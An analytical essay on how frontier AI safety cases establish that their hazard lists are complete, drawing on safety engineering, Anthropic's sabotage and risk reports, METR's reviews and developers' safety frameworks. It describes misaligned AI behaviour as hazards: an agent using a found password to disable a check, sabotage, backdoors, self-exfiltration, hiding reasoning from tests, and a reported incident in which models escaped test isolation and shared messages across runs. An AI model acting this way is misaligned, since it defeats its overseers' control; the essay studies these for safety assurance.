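# Completeness of hazard identification in frontier AI safety cases

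## What is a safety case, and why does it depend on a list of hazards?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to open a plant or release a product. A reviewer then checks it, and a regulator or a board decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence behind those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The author has the burden of proof, so a reader should treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

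Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Today's can write, program and plan across a wide range of tasks.

Safety engineers use several everyday words in narrower senses. Harm is damage to people, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances, and a pathway is a causal route from a hazard to harm. For example, a tank of chlorine at a waterworks is a hazard, and a corroded valve combined with wind blowing towards the town creates a pathway. AI developers often call a written pathway a threat model. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it is rarely zero. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give the example of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radiological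 spill remains however good the engineering is, so the plant's stakeholders have to decide how much of that risk they will tolerate.

### Where safety cases come from

According to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015), a report from the research institute SRI International, the British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore oil industry. Within a decade of their adoption, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though this comparison can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes. Rail operators now also write safety cases, and the UK Ministry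 of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires.

Safety cases moved much of the thinking from the regulator to the company. Older regulation mostly told engineers to use methods based on lessons from past accidents. This approach works well for building codes, but Rushby notes that it does nothing to anticipate new kinds of failure, which is a growing problem as systems become less like their predecessors. A safety case requires the company to work out for itself what could go wrong, so any gaps in the list of hazards come from the company's own analysis.

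AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. Feakins and colleagues cite the paper by Buhl and colleagues and another by Joshua Clymer and colleagues as early examples. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. These are published policies that set out which severe risks a developer tracks and what it will do at given levels of capability. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners believe they do, but some critics think they produce false assurance.

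### An agent with three hazards

Suppose a company wants to release a general-purpose AI agent, a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can edit code in a customer's software and send email from the customer's account. The safety team holds workshops with outside experts to identify hazards, which is roughly the practice that *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) finds in developers' frameworks. The team lists three hazards: the agent might help a user build a weapon capable of mass casualties, help a user carry out cyberattacks, or take actions that nobody authorised, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger.

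Each hazard can have many pathways. In one possible pathway for unauthorised actions, a customer asks the agent to fix a broken payment system. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to switch off a check that is blocking the repair. It leaves the check off, and a thief notices a week later.

The company then sets out its claims as a tree, with the conclusion at the top and its supports underneath:

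- **The agent is safe enough to release.**
  - Claim 1: Help with weapons is under control.
  - Claim 2: Help with cyberattacks is under control.
  - Claim 3: Unauthorised actions by the agent are under control.
  - Claim 4: No major pathway to harm is missing from this case.

"Under control" means that safeguards, or the agent's lack of ability, have reduced the residual risk from that hazard to a level the company can defend. Test results, design documents and expert reviews would appear below each claim as evidence. Claim 4 is the completeness claim, and a large part of the problem is that the tree would still look finished without it.

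Nothing requires a safety case to list these particular hazards. Railway operators can base their hazard lists on a long record of accidents, but Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events a safety case for a frontier model should identify.

### What the completeness claim does

Claims 1 to 3 could all be true of an agent that, without anyone noticing, writes the same subtle weakness into every login page customers ask for. If ten thousand firms accept the code, a criminal who finds the weakness has a way into all of them. Every edit was authorised, no user asked for help with an attack, and no weapon was involved, so the three claims are still true. The conclusion is false, however, so the claims do not entail it.

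The safeguards behind claim 2 deal with users who ask for help breaking in. No user asked for that here, so the safeguards don't address this case, even if "help with cyberattacks" is read broadly enough to include it. A single weak login page is an everyday bug, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that minor risks from AI may become intolerable once they recur on a vast scale.

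A standard example from safety engineering shows how easy this gap is to overlook. Rushby uses an imaginary control system from the manual for Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of drawing safety cases as diagrams. The system has three hazards, H1 to H3. Its designers have eliminated H1, brought the probability of H2 below one in a million per year, and brought that of H3 below one in a thousand. In the diagram, these results support the claim that all *identified* hazards have been dealt with. The assumption "All hazards have been identified" appears in an oval off to one side, with no evidence under it. The conclusion that the system is safe depends on this assumption, because the results cover only the hazards the designers found.

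In the rewritten version, Rushby states the assumption explicitly, "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3", and treats it as logically no different from any other premise, so it needs support too. Rushby proposes to support it with a description of the hazard analysis the engineers performed and reasons to believe that their method finds all the hazards. Those reasons are hard to supply, and the example has only a placeholder for them.

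In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe a similar repair to a hypothetical argument that a developer would spot a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support the argument, covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and the shutdown itself. Even if each stage meets its own deadline, delays between stages can push the total past seven days. The conclusion follows only with an added side-claim that the stages run in sequence without delay, which a reviewer can then challenge.

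Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives the general form. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the subclaims and c for the conclusion. An argument with a gap in it says:

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *suggest* c.

Some missing premise a would turn this into a valid deduction:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *imply* c.

For the agent, a is claim 4.

Nobody can prove that a complex system is safe, and engineers often make good decisions on arguments that fall short of proof, so one could object that requiring deductive reasoning in a safety case is too strict. Rushby agrees that uncertainty is unavoidable but wants all of it in the evidence, where people can weigh it, and none in the reasoning. One reason is that a real safety case is too big for anyone to hold in their head. A reviewer can check a deductive step on its own, but a step with an admitted gap depends on something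 elsewhere to fill it. The other reason is that nobody can tell how large the gap is. If the authors knew anything about the missing premise, they should have written it down, and if they know nothing about it, they can't say how much doubt it adds. This second reason seems too quick to me, because an engineer with records of past omissions might be able to estimate the size of a gap without knowing its contents, but the premise should be written down either way.

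Numbers make the dependence easier to see. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case, risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year, one in ten million, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose the company somehow shows that each of its three hazards contributes at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. The total probability is then at most

6 × 10⁻⁸ + p(unlisted),

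where p(unlisted) is the probability of such an event by any route outside the list. To guarantee a total under the limit, the company has to show that p(unlisted) is below 4 × 10⁻⁸. All the work on weapons, cyberattacks and unauthorised actions leaves that term exactly where it was.

Doubt about a completeness claim can also limit confidence in the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with seven components and calculated that 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming that the components are independent and must all hold. If one of the seven were a completeness claim in which a reviewer had only 80% confidence, and the other six stayed at 99.3%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 77%. Certainty about the other six would raise it only to 80%.

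A list can also name every hazard and still miss a pathway that involves two of them. Rushby criticizes the argument for the three-hazard control system for ignoring such combinations. The agent might have modest hacking skill, which is tolerable because it refuses malicious requests, and a modest tendency to exceed its instructions, which is tolerable because it seldom does much damage. Together, these could lead it to break into another company's server, unasked, to finish a job. A team that assessed each hazard separately could accept both and miss this risk.

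### Why testing cannot fill the gap by itself

The company could test the agent hard to see whether anything bad happens, but it would build each test around a specific hazard. For weapons, specialists write questions whose answers would matter to someone making one, and they decide in advance what score counts as too much help. For cyberattacks, testers set hacking exercises. For unauthorised actions, engineers build a mock office, leave a password in a shared folder and count how often the agent uses it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues follows the same approach, dividing the top claim into several capability "red lines" and offering evidence that the system does not cross them.

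Each of these results concerns a hazard that somebody had already written down. The weak login page would go undetected. The agent might even produce it during a test without anyone marking it as a failure, because the test's rule for what counts as failure comes from the list of hazards.

Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, rather than because test planes didn't crash. They mention birdstrike tests as one step among many. Engineers could design those tests only after someone had identified birds as a hazard.

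In aviation, Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the stage at which engineers check that a system meets its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, and in some cases to the hazard analysis behind them, so more checking against the same requirements would not have helped. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, in which a flight-control function acted on bad data from a single sensor. The safety work had not dealt with the likelihood or dangers of that fault. Their judgement is sweeping and covers only one industry, but they have spent decades in the field.

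Open-ended red-teaming can find hazards that are not on the list. Skilled people attack a system however they like, and sometimes they discover a hazard nobody had considered, which is then added to the list. A safety case is weaker without this exercise, but how much a clean result should reassure a reviewer depends on how likely the testers were to find a missing hazard if there was one. If a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a major hazard is missing, and the red team would catch it 30% of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 41%. With a 95% catch rate, the estimate would fall below 5%. The reviewer needs separate evidence for the catch rate, because a clean result looks the same in both cases.

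There are reasons to suspect that the rate is low for frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that random testing, red-teaming and similar black-box methods deliver "very low confidence", since nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. They also stress that hazards lie in a system's environment, and a general-purpose model has no fixed one. The same agent may be used in a hospital, a bank and a teenager's bedroom. Testers usually examine one copy at a time in a laboratory, where a slightly weak login page is a minor flaw that becomes a route to disaster only after ten thousand firms have installed it.

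## What would it mean for a list of hazards to be complete?

A list of hazards can be complete only relative to something, such as a model of the system. Suppose the company with the email-and-code agent uses a simple model in which the agent has four tools, for reading email, sending email, editing code and running code. The team decides that each tool can go wrong in three ways: the agent uses it without permission, on the wrong target, or with a bad result. That makes a table of twelve boxes, and the team can write something in every box in an afternoon.

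A hazard list is complete relative to a model M if every pathway to harm in M falls under some item on the list. When M is finite, a person or a program can check this by going through the pathways one at a time, so engineers can sometimes prove that the list covers them all.

The weak login page falls in this table's box for "edits code, with a bad result", where the team writes "customer gets a bug" and rates it minor. But M contains only one customer, so it can't represent ten thousand firms sharing the same security flaw. The team drew the system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings, too tightly. It also chose too coarse a level of detail, since the same box holds a misspelt menu item and a security flaw. If the team fixed both problems and filled in a bigger table, that table would be complete relative to a bigger model.

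Completeness relative to the world needs a further premise:

the list covers every pathway in M, and M contains every major pathway in the world, *imply* the list covers every major pathway in the world.

Going through M box by box supports only the first premise. Evidence for the second has to come from outside M, for example from accidents or from people who would have drawn the model differently. A hurried reader could easily take a developer's report of a thorough search of M as support for both premises.

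Under an early engineering definition, analysts should instead know exactly which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate. Taylor (1981) gave this definition in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report for Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and tried it out on a risk analysis for a chemical plant. By this standard, the team could leave two of its twelve boxes empty and still do well, provided it marked them as empty. Marking them is useful because a reviewer can then act on the gaps. The standard doesn't help with types of hazard that nobody has thought of, because nobody can list them as uninvestigated.

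### Known and unknown omissions

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers model the chains of failures that could damage a nuclear reactor and estimate how often each would occur. US nuclear regulators use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about risks that the model doesn't account for (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*). This is different from doubt about something already in the model, such as how often a pump fails or how its seals behave once cooling is lost.

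Engineers leave out many of these risks knowingly. A plant may have no analysis of earthquakes, or of accidents while the reactor is shut down. A team with limited resources may skip fires started by earthquakes because it believes they add little to the risk. In such cases, Drouin and colleagues offer a choice between extending the model and doing a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the omission doesn't matter. Suppose a plant is shut down for 5% of the year and its site has a damaging earthquake once in 10,000 years. If every such earthquake during a shutdown damaged the reactor core, core damage from this cause would occur 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 200,000 years. If the regulator accepts that figure, the team doesn't have to model shutdown earthquakes in detail.

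Engineers can do this only for an omission they can name. For the rest, Drouin and colleagues turn to other methods such as safety margins, which means building in more strength than the analysis calls for. They somewhat blur the line between known and unknown by grouping phenomena that nobody has recognised with effects that analysts haven't agreed how to model, such as ageing and organisational factors. Ageing is a known effect, so an engineer can make a pessimistic assumption about it, which isn't possible for a phenomenon nobody has recognised.

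The car industry addresses unknown hazards more directly. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its specification or performance falls short. For example, an automatic brake's camera might fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. It covers unknown hazardous scenarios in their own clause, separate from the one on residual risk from known scenarios.

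*What is SOTIF?*, a guide from the simulation software maker Ansys, gives the aim as reducing the number of unknown and unsafe situations, especially by making them known. The white lorry is an unknown and unsafe scenario until someone thinks of it. A test drive might make it known, and a better camera might then make it safe. Most situations that nobody has imagined are harmless and belong to the fourth area, unknown and safe, so a team that reports a hundred new scenarios may have found no new hazards.

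A hazard can also be unknown to the people writing a list even though the knowledge needed to add it was published years ago. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted 210 AI safety tests by awareness and understanding of the risk. One category, the "unknown known", is a theoretical risk or documented phenomenon that practitioners currently overlook. Only five of the tests dealt with these, and only two with unknown unknowns, defined as entirely unforeseen behaviour. A team can find unknown knowns by reading more widely or hiring someone who has.

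### Four kinds of gap

The most serious gap is a whole class of hazard that nobody thought of. The login page was an example, because the company had no category for dangerous flaws that no user asked for.

A team can also identify the right class of hazard but miss a pathway within it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example involving scheming, in which an AI covertly works against the people in charge of it. A safety argument included the claim that scheming could cause no harm unless the AI had both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth. The argument didn't show that every pathway needs both. An AI that sabotages a backup system in plain view needs no stealth if nobody is looking at the logs. The reviewers were surprised, because safety engineers normally list hazards and pathways first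 and then argue over each one. The complete safety case, for a firm called RobotCorp, addressed this with a breakdown by pathway and extra controls.

Which of these gaps a team has depends on how broadly it words its headings. If the company had listed "insecure code", the login page would have been a missing pathway in a known class. Comparing developers by how many classes they cover is therefore risky, because one may only be using broader headings.

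A third kind of gap is a missed interaction. In *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), developers first look for ways each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, then for ways subsystems could cause one together. The second search grows quickly, because a list of n items has 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. Three hazards have four combinations, few enough for a team to discuss them all. Twenty hazards have 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations in all. Most are of no interest, but a team needs some reason for skipping them beyond having looked at all twenty hazards individually.

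A list can also become incomplete after the team has finished it. The company might give its agent a tool for making payments, or a customer might connect it to a hospital's records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, mentions a subtler case, in which a model becomes better at learning unfamiliar tasks because it can take in more text at once. This adds no new category of hazard to the list, but it changes the risk in an existing one. A claim that the list is complete therefore needs to include a date and a version number.

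Deliberate exclusions are different from all of these. ISO (2019), an earlier version of the vehicle standard, knowingly left "feature abuse", the intentional alteration of how a system operates, outside its scope. An exclusion like this narrows the conclusion from "the car is safe" to something like "the car is safe if nobody has tampered with it", and a reader can then ask who is addressing tampering.

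This only works if the developer writes the exclusion down and gives a reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's policy 0% for justifying its exclusions, because the policy didn't explain why it left out nuclear and radiological risks, manipulation, and AI research and development. An outsider can't tell from such a policy whether the developer considered manipulation and dismissed it or never discussed it.

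### Complete by logic

A list of hazards can be complete relative to the world and still be nearly useless. Every pathway to harm either involves misuse or doesn't, so no accident could fall outside a list that contained only "misuse" and "not misuse". But an engineer can't design a test or a safeguard for "not misuse".

Dividing "not misuse" further helps, up to a point. The team might split it into cases where the agent pursues a harmful goal, cases where it makes a mistake, and everything else. The heading "makes a mistake" might prompt someone to think of the login page. But the list still covers every case only because it includes "everything else", and each further division needs its own catch-all category, which the team can't work on.

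Philosophers call a remainder of this kind a catch-all hypothesis. In Bayesian reasoning, people assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in, usually assuming that the correct hypothesis is already under consideration. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, challenge that assumption and add a catch-all for the possibility that it is false.

Suppose a company's servers go down. Its engineers suspect a bad update, an attack or a failed disk, with a probability of 30% each, which leaves 10% for anything else. They then rule out the update and the attack. If their evidence fits the two remaining possibilities equally well, the probability of a failed disk rises to 75% and that of "anything else" to 25%, although the engineers have learned nothing about what "anything else" might include. In a safety case, unlisted hazards similarly make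 up a larger share of the remaining risk as a company brings the listed ones under control.

In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into a general argument about science. Scientists often accept a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is reliable only if they have thought of all the plausible ones. The historical record suggests that they often haven't. Darwin, for instance, thought that parents' features directly caused those of their offspring, and didn't consider that a common cause, which we now call genetic material, might produce both. Stanford concluded that today's fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has conceived. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that, on this view, we should treat such theories as useful instruments and not believe that they are true.

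A safety case also works by elimination, so the argument carries over, though imperfectly. Stanford was writing about fundamental science, where a missing theory may require concepts that scientists don't yet have. A missing hazard can be ordinary, and a near miss may reveal it. People can also measure how often hazard analysts overlook things, rather than infer it from nineteenth-century biology. But a safety team's position is worse in another respect. The team can treat its hazard list as an instrument while it designs safeguards, but the decision to release the agent depends on whether claim 4 is true.

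### Can the terms be defined at all?

Stanford's argument assumes that the list either is or isn't complete, even if nobody knows which. Austin Long, a PhD student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, raises a more fundamental objection. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that it isn't clear how to apply the methods of safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether they work, because anyone who tries runs into "thorny scientific problems". Long identifies these with the problems of agent foundations, a field that studies what agents are and how they relate to the world.

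A safety engineer starts by drawing the system boundary. Long writes that a boundary that is too small leaves some risks unaddressed, while one that is too big makes the designer answer for risks they can't control. The engineer then specifies the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Engineers usually concentrate on harm from intended use, and definitions of harm vary. If any of these terms is undefined for a highly capable AI, the claim that "no major pathway is missing" has no settled meaning.

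The boundary is also hard to draw in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. The models had turned an internal package manager, a service that supplies software components, into a message board and shared discoveries between runs that should have been independent. They eventually broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) asks whether the agent in this incident was the model's weights, a single running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole cluster. Each answer would call for different fixes.

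Even so, this incident is weaker support for Long than it may seem, because a safety team can choose a boundary without a theory of what an agent is. It could have drawn one around all the runs and the services they shared, which would have included the package manager. Nuclear engineers, too, assess reactors without an agreed way to model organisations. AI is harder, though, because the agents themselves found the channel. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* contrasts AIXI, an idealised agent that stands apart from its environment, with agents that are part of the environment they reason about. The second kind of agent can change which parts of the world it is connected to, so an adequate boundary may later become inadequate. A team could widen the boundary to include the whole internet, but it would then have Long's other problem of answering for things it doesn't control.

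Operating conditions are a bigger difficulty for a general-purpose model. A carmaker can limit automated driving to motorways in daylight. A company that sells one agent to hospitals, banks and teenagers has no comparable limit. It also has to consider deliberate misuse, which the usual focus on intended use leaves out. Part of the answer is to divide the work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that engineers typically use safety cases for components within an overall case for the application. A hospital could write the overall case for its own use of the agent and rely on the developer's case for the model. But no single customer would see the login page spreading across ten thousand others, so the developer would still have to look for such hazards.

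The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. A threshold such as the 1,000 deaths in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is clear enough to work with, but people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a team can't list every route to an outcome it can't recognise.

So Long is right about a claim that a list includes every pathway by which a general-purpose agent could cause any kind of harm, anywhere, but a narrower claim can have a definite meaning. The company might write: "As of 1 March, this case omits no major pathway by which version 3 of the agent, counting all its copies and the services they share, could cause 1,000 deaths while doing bookkeeping for accounting firms." That claim may be false and is hard to support, but a reviewer knows what would count against it. Its weak point is "while doing bookkeeping". OpenAI's models were meant to stay inside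 their tests, so the company making this claim also needs evidence that its agent will stay within the stated conditions.

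## How do frontier AI developers identify hazards now?

The bookkeeping company knows what it is claiming, but it still needs a list of hazards and would find few worked examples to copy. AI developers have been publishing policies on severe risks since 2023. Since 2025 Anthropic has also published arguments that come close to being safety cases for particular models. In most of these documents, the developer explains at length why a listed risk is low and gives much less space to how it got onto the list.

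### The proposals of 2024

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed searching for hazards one subsystem at a time. The search depends on how the team divides up the system, so a team that leaves out its customers' software won't find a hazard there. Most of their 2024 paper covers the next stage, arguing that a risk is low because the AI isn't capable of the harm, safeguards would stop it, the AI wouldn't try to cause it, or a trustworthy AI adviser says the system is safe.

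Buhl and colleagues mainly wanted to persuade companies and governments to adopt safety cases. They recommended that companies set up processes for writing and reviewing them, and that governments support outside reviewers and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules. Their sketch assumes that the red lines have already been chosen. This is reasonable in an illustration, but it doesn't help a team choose its own red lines.

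In November 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute published a more detailed template for a single danger, hacking. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model lacks the hacking skill to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer first writes risk models, which describe how someone might use the AI in an attack. From each risk model it derives proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the hard parts of the attack. It then sets the test conditions and links the results to the main claim. For example, if a risk model describes a novice attacking a water company's control network, the proxy task might be to break into a practice network with similar flaws, and the evidence might be that the AI failed all fifty attempts.

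If nobody writes up an attack as a risk model, it gets no proxy task and no test, and the finished chain of risk models, tasks and tests shows no obvious gap. Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm are partly protected against this, because most serious attacks need certain basic skills. A model that can't find a simple flaw in a practice network probably can't carry out the unlisted attacks either. These arguments lose that protection once models can pass the easy exercises.

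### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Anthropic (2025) assessed sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, a model it had already released, in a pilot report. Sabotage risk here means the risk that the model will, on its own, take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. Its staff couldn't agree on a precise probability because they didn't think they understood the pathways to catastrophe well enough.

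The report lists nine pathways. Opus 4 might quietly do poor work across safety research, or sabotage particular safety projects. It might plant backdoors in code for a later misaligned model to use, or poison the training data for later models. It might leak secrets to damage Anthropic, copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside the company. It might also sabotage research at other large AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

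Anthropic concentrated on its own offices and on major governments because it believed that the model would have the most powerful means available to it there. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it doesn't show that the nine pathways are the only ones there, and Anthropic calls them only the "most salient" ones. The table of contents has no entry on how Anthropic searched for pathways. It does list a section called "Other Pathways", so Anthropic evidently knew that the list was open-ended, but that section takes up less than a page, compared with about fourteen for the nine.

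The exclusions are clearer. Anthropic leaves out harm in which people's own malicious actions play a central role, as well as lesser faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and writing code that merely passes the tests. Other parts of a safety programme may cover these, but the weak login page could still be missed. The nearest pathway, on code backdoors, involves a model trying to help its successors. An agent that writes the same flaw ten thousand times out of habit has no such aim and isn't following a malicious user's instructions.

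Before turning to the pathways, Anthropic argues that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, can't reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. These general claims support completeness more than the list of pathways does, because they also apply to pathways that nobody listed. For example, a model that can't carry out a long covert plan can't follow any pathway that requires one, whether or not it is on the list. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence is reassuring about harm that takes sustained, undetected effort, but less so about harm from a single action.

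It also expected the claims to expire, since models might soon be able to subvert its assessments deliberately. The claims expired quickly. Frontier models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a developer can no longer rely on the first claim to cover hazards missing from its list.

Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the pilot. METR saw an unredacted version, questioned staff and had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions. The final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in response.

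METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each major claim separately. One is the completeness claim that low risk on pathways 1 to 9 indicates low sabotage risk overall. The reviewers wrote this claim down as a premise, as Rushby asks, agreed with it, and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it "sufficient". Outside reviewers rarely give any verdict on such a claim, but a one-word grade is hard to build on because another reviewer can't tell from it what would have changed METR's mind.

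METR disagreed mainly with the claim that Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning. Its reviewers thought the model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal, though they considered this unlikely and still judged the overall risk low. Anthropic had further evidence specific to each of the nine listed pathways. Its case against any unlisted pathway rests only on the general claims, so doubt about one of those claims matters more there.

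### From nine pathways to eight

By February 2026 Anthropic had followed the pilot with a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader Risk Report. The Risk Report lists eight numbered pathways, again followed by "Other pathways", and treats automated research and development as a separate threat model. The last three pathways are the same as in 2025, each numbered one lower, so Anthropic seems to have edited the old list. That is fine, provided someone also looks for what a more capable model could do that earlier models could not.

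Outside reviews continued with METR (2026), which reviewed the sabotage report of 11 February and then a revised version of 3 March. For the second review, METR received the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought some parts needed more analysis.

Anthropic had argued that there was little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. The worry is that automated research could improve AI faster than anyone can make it safe. In a separate review, *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), METR objects that the argument misses a substantial speed-up of research before full automation. For instance, two researchers with AI assistants might do the work of ten while people still sign off every experiment. This is a missing pathway within a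 known class of hazard, and Anthropic's internal review had not settled the matter. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

This omission shows that outsiders with access to the full argument can find gaps in a list that a capable team has already checked, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often such gaps occur. But METR depends on the developer for nonpublic evidence, and a reviewer who starts from the developer's threat models may spend less time looking for different ones.

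Anthropic narrowed another argument three days after publishing it. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April. The company then reworded two sections to make clear that it was discussing risks from failures like those it had already identified in this model, "not all future alignment risks". It also clarified that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The edits were small, but a reader of the first version could reasonably have thought that the argument covered more than it did.

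The August 2026 report again has eight pathways for misalignment, and covers events up to 15 July. The most capable model it covered at that date was one Anthropic used only internally, and the company released Claude Opus 5 afterwards. The newsletter author thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an outside review and had not. Given what METR found when it reviewed the February report, an outside review looks like it would have been worth the small effort.

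### What the safety frameworks list

A safety framework sets out in advance which risks a company will look for in any model, whereas a risk report covers particular models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. In an earlier edition, METR found that every framework it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a pause.

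OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or irreparable. Risks have to be measurable because the list triggers safeguards, and the company needs to know when a model has reached a threshold. But this requirement makes the list a poor basis for a completeness claim, because it can leave out lethal hazards that no one has a test for.

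In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the earlier framework as still the foundation of its approach, but the new document has a different set of categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Manipulation was not among the three tracked areas of 2025, and OpenAI calls its risk tier for manipulation exploratory.

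The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and a more tentative approach to misalignment. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for CBRN and AI research. It listed hacking as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for it.

| Framework | CBRN | Cyberattacks | AI research by AI | Manipulation | Loss of control |
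|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical | Tracked | Tracked | Not tracked | Not a tracked area |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Tiers | Tiers | Under loss of control | Exploratory | Tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Exploratory |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Threshold | Under investigation | Threshold | No threshold | Sabotage report |

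The three companies build similar products, so the technology doesn't explain the differences between their lists. Some differences reflect broader or narrower headings, and a company may study a risk without giving it a threshold. But the companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list, and OpenAI has given two different answers in its own documents.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found that developers describe workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method for finding hazards. OpenAI's 2026 framework largely fits that description. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks and develop threat models, and describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and on feedback from academics, specialists, industry bodies and governments. In the section on identification, OpenAI doesn't explain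 how these processes are structured. An engineer who used HAZOP, for example, would at least name the method, so that a reviewer could ask for the worksheets.

Google DeepMind explains a little more of its reasoning. It looks for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then for the minimum capabilities each path requires. This is the right order, but any gap in the list of paths carries over to the list of capabilities. The hard part, deciding which paths are "main" and "foreseeable", is also left to the analysts' judgement.

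These are public summaries, and the companies may have better methods in private, so a method's absence from a framework is only weak evidence that the safety team doesn't use it. But reviewers can't treat a method they can't see as a reason to accept the hazard list.

OpenAI's document contains some good practice. It explains one known gap, saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also commits the company to recording why it accepts a risk and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Its examples of loss of control include a model that can "insert subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". An analyst could identify the weak login page from this example by asking what would happen if a model inserted such flaws by accident.

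### Capabilities and context

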